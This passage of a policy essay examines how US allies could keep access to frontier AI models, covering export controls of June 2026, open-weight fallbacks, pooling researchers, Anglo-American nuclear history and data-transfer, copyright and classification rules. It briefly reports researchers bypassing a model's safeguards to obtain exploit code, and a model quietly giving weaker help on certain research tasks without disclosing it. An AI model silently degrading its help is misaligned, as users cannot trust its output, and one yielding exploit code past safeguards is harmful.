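In both arrangements, neither party can act without the other. The United States supplies the bomb and the code, and the ally supplies the aircraft and the pilot. With a hosted model, the owner supplies the weights and the key, and the ally supplies the data centre and the power. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik air base, where the United States kept some of its bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. The Americans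 ran the base on generators for about a week. These actions disrupted the base but brought Turkey no closer to being able to use the bombs. A host government that seized a data centre without the keys would likewise be unable to run the model.

Sharing AI models differs from sharing nuclear bombs because allies use the two differently. A bomb can deter an enemy while it sits in a vault, so an ally loses little from day to day if the US president can veto its use. A model is useful only while it is running, and an ally that relies on it would notice a veto within minutes. The ally would also have to keep asking for new models, because each needs replacing after a year or less, while bombs last for decades. Stolen weights, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied any number of times, so a careful owner might be stricter with a model than the United States is with its bombs.

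Britain's nuclear arrangement with the United States is closer to handing over a model's weights. British submarines carry American Trident missiles with Britain's own warheads, and the prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But the missiles come from a stock shared with the United States and go back there for maintenance. If Washington withdrew its help, Britain could keep using them for a while, but probably not for many years. An ally that had the weights of an American model but no promise of the next version would be in the same position.

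Allied defence ministers have also debated nuclear policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group since the 1960s. Allies had no such forum for AI when the United States restricted two models in June 2026.

### The controls of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By June, its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, could join once they met the company's security requirements. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic also invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

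On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public, while only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either version, or giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone that day and left its other models on.

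Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate reason allies lost access to Fable 5 was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, allies lost Fable 5 because of a skill that a Chinese model also had.

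The letter of 12 June used a new legal basis, treating the use of cloud software from abroad as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such use was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order.

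Hosting the weights abroad would not have helped the allies. The order covered transfers inside a foreign country and access by any foreigner, so Anthropic would have had to cut off access to a copy in Frankfurt, just as it did to its servers at home. An ally that already had the weights could have kept using them, though perhaps in breach of American law.

The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. ENISA learned that it would not get access after all. A few days later, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving certain "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

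On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all were American. Semafor also reports that officials had worried about partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company, so an ally's business ties can evidently make officials less willing to share a model with it.

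OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only to about 20 companies. No export order required this, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the government had asked for a limited start and knew who the partners were. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release, but it objected to making such a process the long-term default. The public got access on 9 July, as Axios reported in *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). From 26 June until 1 July, when Fable 5 came back, a government that had bought from both companies as a precaution could not get the newest model from either.

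The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide with a stricter filter, which blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Customers abroad had to accept the change, and foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access again. It also quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, who wanted trusted partners to help shape such controls instead of having them imposed.

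In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that the administration was thinking about cybersecurity at home and did not seriously consider its allies. This is more worrying for them than deliberate pressure would have been, because a government can try to avoid a quarrel with Washington but can do little about a dispute between Washington and an American company. Still, the controls ended quickly, and American developers have strong reasons to want foreign customers back. An 18-day interruption is a nuisance for someone translating letters but much more dangerous for a water company trying to repair its software before attackers find the flaws.

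### How far behind the fallback is

An ally that loses access can fall back on an open-weight model if it has downloaded the file and has the chips to run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days these models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of abilities, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

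The gap used to be longer. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after its release. They matched GPT-4o seven months after its release in May 2024. These comparisons use different tests, so they show the trend only roughly.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Less than six weeks later, the model was three months behind. In October, nobody could yet use it as a fallback because Moonshot had not published the weights. It was selling access over the internet and had promised to publish them by 4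 November.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, the field that led to the June controls. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap there at six to seven months. Some of this gap may be deliberate. Maier describes how Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. A government with the weights could try to train the ability back in, but it would need the right data and people.

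Months-old hacking skills are still dangerous. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used such fixes to work out the flaws in Firefox and wrote attacks that need only one click from the victim. An ally's enemies can download the same model, so an ally with nothing better has lost the advantage that Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders.

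### Is a follower enough?

A fast follower is a developer that stays a few months behind frontier developers while spending much less. China's open-weight developers and France's Mistral work this way. If allies could rely on a follower of their own, they would not need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to reach the frontier.

There is a good case for sharing finished models, even if they trail the best by three or four months. That delay matters little for most office work, since a model that was excellent in September can still summarise a contract in December. An ally that runs the model itself can train it on private data without showing them to a foreign company, and nobody abroad can switch it off. Restricted skills spread too, and Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. Having the second-best model already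 running at home also improves the ally's bargaining position, because a threat to withdraw the best one is less serious.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht accepts several of these advantages but thinks they don't justify building a follower. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, and those models decide economic and military contests, then "second place is no consolation". If it continues to sell them, allies can import better models than a follower would produce and avoid the cost of building one.

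He also expects followers to fall further behind once access closes. They learn a great deal by using the leading models and training their own on the answers, which they couldn't do with a model they can't access. The leaders would also have better AI agents to help with their research. Published estimates of the lag could then be misleading, because testers can compare open-weight models only with the closed models they can use.

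Leicht's dilemma is strongest if access is either fully open or permanently closed, but in June 2026 it was neither. An ally's follower protects it well against a short interruption but poorly against a long one. Suppose the follower is three months behind when access closes, and then progresses at half the leaders' speed. After 18 days, it would be about 3.3 months behind, which hardly matters. After a year, it would be nine months behind.

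The ally's use of the model also matters. A tax office has no competitors, so an older model can keep doing the same work, though a new one might do it somewhat better. But a team defending a power grid competes with attackers, who may have a better model. Leicht is more convincing about uses like this, where governments are also most likely to restrict access and open models lag most. For the rest of the economy, he seems to underrate the value of keeping existing systems running.

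Leicht himself comes close to this view in the essay on importing AI. He recommends buying the best models from abroad while close allies keep a follower among them as a shared fallback, and suggests that this role might keep Mistral viable. But he worries about the expense. If following costs a fixed share of what the leaders spend, it will cost more as they spend more, while most of the revenue goes to them. He also warns governments against making ministries and companies use the weaker model just to give it customers.

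For now, the best follower is Chinese. Allies of the United States may not want to run a power grid with it, even on their own chips, because nobody can fully check a model for hidden behaviour. Its developer, Moonshot, could also stop publishing its weights. A US-led pool would then have Ergo, which is about six months behind. A middle-power pool that wanted independence from both the United States and China would have only what its own developers could build.

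The fallback also needs compute. An ally that buys access over the internet runs the model on the owner's chips, so if it loses access, it loses the use of both. All the work would then move to domestic data centres that already have customers, so a government would have to decide in advance whether hospitals, the army or banks come first.

A government can store a model's weights for use in a crisis, but they quickly become outdated. To maintain a useful fallback, governments would have to keep paying a team to train new versions, even in years when access is open and the team's model seems least necessary.

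## Bringing researchers together

The team that trains those new versions may be harder to assemble than the chips it uses. Soldiers from two armies can hold neighbouring stretches of a front without ever meeting, but researchers building a frontier model all work on the same system, so one person's change to the training data can spoil a colleague's experiment with the model's design. If three countries each keep 50 good researchers on a national project, the best-shot rule means the allies are only as capable as the best of their three models. The 150 researchers would have to work as one team to build a better one.

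Much of what such a team knows is unwritten. An engineer who has watched several training runs fail learns to spot early signs of trouble, and new colleagues learn this mostly by working alongside that engineer. The economist Enrico Moretti found that inventors produce more patents after moving to a place with more inventors in their field. Abecassis and colleagues argue in the *Blueprint* that a frontier project also needs a critical mass of leading researchers. They cite Meta, which had plenty of compute and data but seemed to struggle partly because it had too few such people. The *Blueprint* proposes gathering a coalition's researchers at a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. A country could keep its data centre at home but might therefore have to send its best researchers abroad.

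### Who the 87 researchers are

Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about finding researchers. They report that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that middle powers could "call home" many of them.

The list comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, where researchers choose labels for their own profiles. It contains the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. The count combines origin and workplace:

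| | Works in the US or China | Works elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from the US or China | Not counted | Counted |
| Comes from elsewhere | Counted | Counted |

A French researcher who has spent 20 years in California counts toward the total of 87, and so does an American professor at Oxford. A Russian in Moscow would count too, though a coalition of democracies would be unlikely to hire one. The total does not separate out those who already work in a middle power, who would be the easiest to recruit.

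A count based on conference papers is less encouraging. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that people of American or Chinese origin, judged by where they took their first degree, made up 75% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019. That left a quarter from all other countries.

Researchers may also be unwilling to return to their home countries. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. Many Chinese researchers had reasons to leave, including visa delays, suspicion of espionage and a Chinese industry that had begun to offer work at the frontier. A Canadian or French researcher in California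 has probably had less reason to go home.

Still, a few returners can make a big difference. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The rest of a team can be local. Of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers, over half had never held a position outside China (Hoover Institution, 2026). A coalition may need only a handful of exceptional leaders from abroad if it has enough good engineers for them to lead.

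Citations are a poor guide to who those leaders should be. They build up over a career, which favours older academics, and a much-cited professor may have excellent ideas but never have managed a training run on 100,000 chips. Companies also publish less of their best work than they used to. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Industry produced 19 of them in 2022 but only six in 2024, even as its share of notable new models grew.

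### Where researchers work and move

Researchers are nonetheless spread far more evenly than compute. Stanford HAI counted about 221,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, compared with 49,000 in Germany, 34,000 in Britain, 31,000 in Canada and 19,000 in France. Including Italy and Japan, the six other G7 countries had about 153,000, or 69% of the American total. The *Blueprint* put their combined compute at only 7% of American compute. The Stanford data exclude China. They also cover far more people than the few thousand who work at a frontier laboratory, so they are a better guide to how many people a coalition could train or hire than to how many could lead a frontier project today.

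The United States is also attracting fewer newcomers. Its net gain of these researchers, measured as a rolling 12-month average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year.

Middle powers have gained little from this so far. Canada and Germany both lost slightly more researchers than they gained in 2025. Many who might once have gone to America are staying in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of the researchers with first degrees from China were still there in 2025. A middle-power project could try to recruit people before they settle in California, which should be easier than persuading them to leave.

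### The cost of a team

Leicht estimates that staff would cost a middle-power project about $65 billion over four years, roughly an eighth of its total budget. His main items come to slightly less:

| Item | Leicht's estimate | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 founders | $2.5 billion | $357 million |
| About 150 senior researchers | $10 billion | $67 million |
| About 3,000 other staff | $40 billion | $13 million |
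| Compensation for lost shares | At least $10 billion | $3 million |

These sums are so large because Leicht wants most of the staff to come from frontier laboratories. Employees there receive much of their pay in shares, which they earn gradually and partly lose if they leave early. A government project has no valuable shares to offer, so it would have to pay cash.

Leicht presents the figures as speculation and defends only their order of magnitude. They are not quite consistent, since he puts senior pay at $5–8 million a year, which comes to $3–5 billion over four years for 150 people, well short of $10 billion. The total depends most on the pay of the 3,000 other staff, which works out at an average of over $3 million a year. If they accepted $1 million a year, the total would fall to about $35 billion.

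Money may not be enough, either. Leicht bases senior pay on what Meta reportedly offered top researchers, but he says internal disputes still troubled Meta's laboratory in June 2026. He would recruit respected founders first, because researchers judge a project by its leaders. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that many prominent scientists dislike development behind closed doors and might prefer a public project. Nobody can know how many would move until a government makes a serious offer.

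### Visas, vetting and trade secrets

Visas are the easiest obstacle for a host country to remove. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and received enough applications to fill the places within two days. Few applicants were likely to be frontier researchers, but the program shows how quickly a government can create a route for skilled workers.

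Security clearance takes longer. Britain normally expects ten years' residence for its highest level of vetting, so a British researcher returning from a long career in California might need an exception. Members of a coalition would also have to trust one another's checks. In a US-led pool, the United States may not trust even cleared allies. The order of June 2026 barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's newest models.

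The knowledge that makes recruits valuable is also legally sensitive. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, because patents would reveal them. California law lets most employees leave for a competitor and use their general skills there, but they may not take code, documents or specific secrets. Leicht calls hiring from rivals "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", and American laboratories routinely hire from one another.

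The law would be harsher on a government project, because under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can lead to 15 years in prison. A researcher who remembers a useful technique is probably safe, but one who keeps a few old files could face criminal prosecution as well as a civil lawsuit. Leicht also expects hiring to bring in fewer secrets over time, since laboratories increasingly keep their teams apart.

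### When the staff are AI agents

According to Leicht, AI agents in modern laboratories already write and run much of the code and report the results, while people supply ideas and attend meetings. He expects agents to outnumber humans at frontier developers in 2027. Unlike human researchers, agents need no visas and can work in any data centre with enough chips. But a new project would not have its own frontier model, so it would have to get its best agents from the companies it hoped to catch up with.

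Those companies can refuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation said the model would give weaker help with building frontier language models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, the affected tasks included pretraining systems, chip design and "distributed training infrastructure". A coalition with data centres in several countries would need help with the last of these.

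At first, users could not see when the restriction applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hidden restrictions are especially harmful in research, because a team whose experiment fails cannot tell whether the idea or the code was bad. The Next Web (2026) reports that after protests, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible within two days, but kept it in place.

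If agents made each of a project's 3,000 employees three times as productive, losing access to them would be like losing 6,000 people overnight. Leicht proposes spending $3 billion on foreign agents over the first 18 months and replacing them once the project has its own. He suggests that OpenAI might sell access if Anthropic would not, though both companies are subject to the same government.

The project could fall back on open-weight models such as Kimi here too. Agents built on them would be weaker, which is one reason Leicht expects followers to lose ground. Weaker agents would slow a coalition down but would not make its project impossible, since Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite restricted access to American models.

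### Britain's atomic scientists

The closest precedent for pooling researchers began in March 1940, when Otto Frisch, an Austrian, and Rudolf Peierls, a German, both refugees at Birmingham University, worked out that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 could make a bomb. A British committee confirmed in July 1941 that the bomb was feasible, and Britain became the first state to decide to build one, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

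President Franklin D. Roosevelt soon proposed a joint project. The British thought they were ahead in the science and showed little interest. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had already warned against leaving the work to the Americans, because he did not want to be completely at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted that neighbour.

Within a year, Britain had lost its advantage. The US Army took over the American programme, the Manhattan Project, and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Britain did not have the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. In August 1942 the minister responsible, Sir John Anderson, offered closer cooperation, but Fakley writes in *The British Mission* (1983) that the Americans probably no longer expected Britain to contribute anything useful. Groves's security rules cut the exchange of information to little more than two technical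 subjects. The British considered going ahead alone but concluded that they could not finish in time to affect the war in Europe.

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute on 19 August 1943. Their *Quebec Agreement* (1943) aimed to pool "all available British and American brains and resources". Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange information freely, but a committee would decide case by case what they could share about large plants. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

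Scientists began moving within months. The American programme's expected cost had already passed $1 billion, while Britain was spending about £500,000 (roughly $2 million) a year. James Chadwick, Britain's senior scientist on the project, gave up the idea of a wartime bomb programme in Britain and sent people to America. About 35 went to Berkeley and 19 to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Six of the 19 led joint groups, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that helped compress the bomb's core evenly. The Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium. Groves praised their work but thought the United States could have managed without them.

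Britain gained more than it contributed. Its scientists came home with knowledge that Fakley considers vital to the later British bomb. But they knew less about making plutonium on an industrial scale, which Britain would have to do itself.

### How the exchange ended

In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", in the words of *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Brown notes that Roosevelt, who died the following April, never told any member of his government about the agreement.

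His successor, Harry Truman, signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada in November 1945. When Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, asked for help with plutonium plants, Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work and deserved the information, as a State Department official recorded in a later memorandum (Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*).

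Congress ended the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. Early drafts had allowed some exchange with other countries, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened opponents of sharing. The final law made it a crime to share restricted atomic information, even with Britain, and allowed the death penalty in the most serious cases.

Britain secretly began its own weapons programme in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. It had some leverage over the United States because the wartime partners shared uranium from the Belgian Congo. Britain was stockpiling ore while the American programme ran short, so the United States reopened talks in 1947. Under the resulting deal, the United States got most of the new ore and Britain got information in nine areas, though less than it wanted. Hopes of a joint programme collapsed in February 1950, when Britain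 discovered that Klaus Fuchs, one of its 19 scientists at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Full nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958.

Britain and the United States took a year from Anderson's offer to agree to move the scientists, and the move itself took months. Britain would have had a much better bargaining position in 1941, when it still knew things the Americans needed. Allies with valuable AI researchers have a similar reason to negotiate early. They also have reason to get the promise into law, because Churchill relied on a private understanding with Roosevelt that was worth little once Congress had legislated.

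British scientists kept what they had learned after the McMahon Act cut them off, and it stayed useful because the physics of a bomb was the same in 1952 as in 1945. If AI researchers were cut off from a leading laboratory, much of their knowledge would be out of date within a year or two. But they could change employers far more easily, because the leading AI developers are private companies, while the Manhattan Project was a government program.

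In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped Americans from helping Britain build an atomic bomb, but William Penney, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, was still free to lead the British programme. A similar law today could also cut off AI agents. If a coalition's agents run on American servers, Washington can stop their work in a day.

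## Data rules, secrecy and national control

Once a coalition has chips and researchers, it must agree on what data the model may be trained on and who may use the model. Its members have different laws on privacy, copyright and secrecy. Most of these laws make a joint project slower and more expensive but don't prevent it. Rules on military secrets can stop a project altogether, as can a dispute over who controls the finished model.

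### Personal data

Privacy law has a fairly small effect on pretraining. As Abecassis and colleagues note, most of the data needed for frontier models is already public on the internet. Each member can collect the same web pages at home, so nobody has to send them across a border. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal details on public pages, so a European developer needs a legal ground for using them, but it would need one for a purely national model too.

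In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. If regulators treated a model's weights as personal data, the rules on sending data abroad could apply each time the sites of a joint training run exchanged weights. Developers can reduce this risk by removing personal details from the training data.

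Hospital records, tax files and users' questions are harder to share. The GDPR restricts their transfer to countries outside the EU. The simplest way to meet its conditions is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, data can then go there as freely as to another EU member. Japan, South Korea and Britain have such decisions, and Brazil received one in January 2026. Canada has one that covers businesses, and Australia has none. A middle-power pool could therefore move European data easily between most of its likely members.

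Transfers to the United States have a much less secure basis. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, began challenging them after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The EU's top court struck down the Safe Harbour agreement in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020, because American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The current agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. It is open to American companies that promise to follow its rules, but not to federal laboratories. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026.

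The framework is still in force, but it faces two threats. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, lost a case against it in September 2025, and his appeal is pending before the EU's top court. Then, in June 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework. EU law requires an independent regulator. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues that the whole framework has collapsed because the EU's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. EU and US officials told Duball's conference in November that the ruling made no practical difference. Neither view is neutral, since the officials were defending their own agreement and noyb wants to end it. But two earlier agreements have been annulled, so a coalition would be unwise to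 rely on this one alone for a project lasting several years.

Losing the framework would be expensive but would not end transfers. After 2020, companies turned to standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved terms that bind whoever receives the data. The sender has to assess whether the other country's surveillance laws undermine the contract, and can misjudge this. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under such clauses.

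Eight of the 14 jurisdictions in Cullen International's *Global trends in cloud regulation* (2025) require companies to keep at least some personal data within their borders. Paulger (2026), in *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region*, describes how widely rules on sending data abroad vary in Asia and the Pacific. India allows transfers unless its government restricts them, while Vietnam has strict requirements for data it considers "core" or "important". Australia created a list of approved destinations in 2024 but had not put any country on it by July 2026. Indonesia's law has been enforceable since October 2024, but without detailed rules, companies cannot be sure which safeguards it requires. That uncertainty could delay a project longer than a strict rule would, because lawyers cannot say whether the project complies.

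These laws matter most once people start using the model. A German clinic that borrows idle Korean chips during the Korean night sends patients' details abroad with every request. The EU's decision on South Korea allows this, but the clinic would need contractual clauses to use chips in Australia. Allies can therefore combine nearly all their inference capacity, but only for requests that may legally leave the country. National security work is outside the GDPR, so privacy law restricts a joint military model less than a shared medical one.

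### American orders in European data centres

American law can reach data stored in Europe. In 2013, American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers any data in an American provider's "possession, custody, or control". An American company can usually retrieve files from its subsidiary's servers in Frankfurt, so an order to the parent company covers those files.

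Under the GDPR, a foreign court order alone is not sufficient reason to send data abroad, so a company can face contradictory demands. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American judge to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has a special agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia were the first to make such agreements. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, but added that this had never happened.

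Prosecutors use the CLOUD Act in criminal investigations, so an allied ministry training a model is an unlikely target. Governments have more reason to worry about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. According to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026), officials can compel American technology providers to help with this collection until March 2027, and Congress is considering whether to renew the law.

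Members of a US-led pool may accept this exposure. Australia chose Amazon to build a cloud for its top-secret data, and Independent Australia quotes the government's hope for "deeper collaboration between the US and Australia". A middle-power pool has good reason to keep sensitive work off American-run servers. Encryption helps only partly, because ordinary chips must decrypt data before processing it. France restricts who may own the provider. Under its SecNumCloud security label, shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together. A French company can then run Microsoft's or Google's cloud software in its own data centres, controlling the data but still needing the American company's updates.

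### Copyright

Developers copy text before they train on it, and countries disagree about whether this needs the owner's permission. Japan has allowed copying for data analysis since 2019, even for commercial purposes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner. The EU allows it too, but owners can opt out unless the developer is a research organisation. Britain has allowed it since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. According to *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, an opinion article in The Strategist, the risk of lawsuits deters AI companies from training models in Australia.

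A coalition could work around some of these differences by choosing which site trains on each text. In data-parallel training, each site trains on a different share of the data, so a Japanese site could use books that an Australian site could not legally copy. The Australian site would receive only gradients or weights.

Courts disagree, however, on whether weights can contain a copy. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled that an image model from Stability AI was not an infringing copy of the photographs it had learned from, because it did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, because users could get the models to reproduce them. Higher courts could change either ruling, but for now the same file might be lawful in one member state and infringe copyright in another.

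The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from training, and the Act's preamble extends this to models trained elsewhere. A coalition that wants to use its model in Europe may therefore have to leave some text out of its training data or pay for it.

Copyright payments could be large, but they are small compared with the cost of a frontier project. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over pirated books. That is 0.3% of the $500 billion Leicht proposes spending on a joint project. Governments can also change copyright law for a project they consider important, though authors and publishers would resist.

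### Military and intelligence data

Secrecy rules can shut members out of a project. A classified document has a level, such as "secret", and often a list of the countries that may see it. The American marking "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" means officials may release the document to Australia and Britain. When a new document draws on several others, it normally takes the highest level among them and keeps only the countries on every list.

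If officials treated a model's weights in the same way, three allies could find that one of them had no right to the result:

| Source | Countries that may see it |
|---|---|
| British sonar recordings | Britain, United States, Australia |
| American satellite images | United States, Britain |
| Australian radar data | Australia, United States, Britain |
| A model trained on all three | United States, Britain |

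In this invented example, Australia contributed data but could not have the model. Engineers cannot reliably remove one source from finished weights the way an official can black out a paragraph in a report. The weakest-link rule therefore applies again, and the restrictions on the most tightly controlled source determine who can have the result. The allies could train a second version without the satellite images, but that would require another training run and probably produce a weaker model.

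American arms-export rules add further restrictions. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical information about weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Showing such information to a foreign colleague counts as an export, even in an office in Texas. An ally that receives the information needs American permission to pass it on. So a European team that trained a model on controlled American data might need Washington's permission to share the weights with a third country.

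AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has loosened these rules for its members. It is best known for its nuclear-powered submarine project, but its second part, Pillar II, covers AI and other advanced technology. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to exchange most ITAR items without a licence. The most sensitive technologies, which are set out in a list, still need one.

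In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, Sofi (March 2026) argues that licences are no longer the main obstacle. Australia and the United States still do not recognise each other's security clearances, so researchers must be vetted twice, and companies fear harsh penalties for minor mistakes. But Sofi's main complaint is about the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to link the Energy Department's supercomputers for AI. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American. The order offered only to explore collaboration with other countries "to the extent appropriate". AUKUS did not give allies access, because it is a defence partnership and the computers belong to the Energy Department.

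Sofi proposes giving allied governments the kind of research agreement American companies already have. The department would approve some subjects in advance and review others case by case. If Australia trained a model on its submarines' sonar recordings, it would own the model and decide who else could have it, and technical safeguards would stop the Americans from using it on their own.

The legal part of this proposal is modest, but the safeguards would be harder than Sofi suggests when he calls the security work "operational adaptation, not architectural redesign". When an ally hosts an American model, the model's owner still controls access to it. Australia would need the same control over its own material inside an American government laboratory whose staff run the machines. Still, Sofi argues persuasively that the obstacle is policy. Five English-speaking allies, including the three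 in AUKUS, have coordinated classified research for decades, so Washington could open the computers to them if it wanted to.

A middle-power pool would avoid ITAR as long as it used only its members' own data. Avoiding ITAR becomes difficult when those data describe American-made weapons, which many of the likely members use.

### Training without moving the data

Federated learning offers a partial way around several of these rules, because it trains a shared model while each member's data stay at home. In each round, the sites train their own copies of the model and send the new weights to a coordinating server. The server averages them, usually giving more influence to sites with more data, and sends back the result. A round of DiLoCo works in much the same way, but engineers use DiLoCo mainly to save bandwidth and federated learning mainly to keep data in place.

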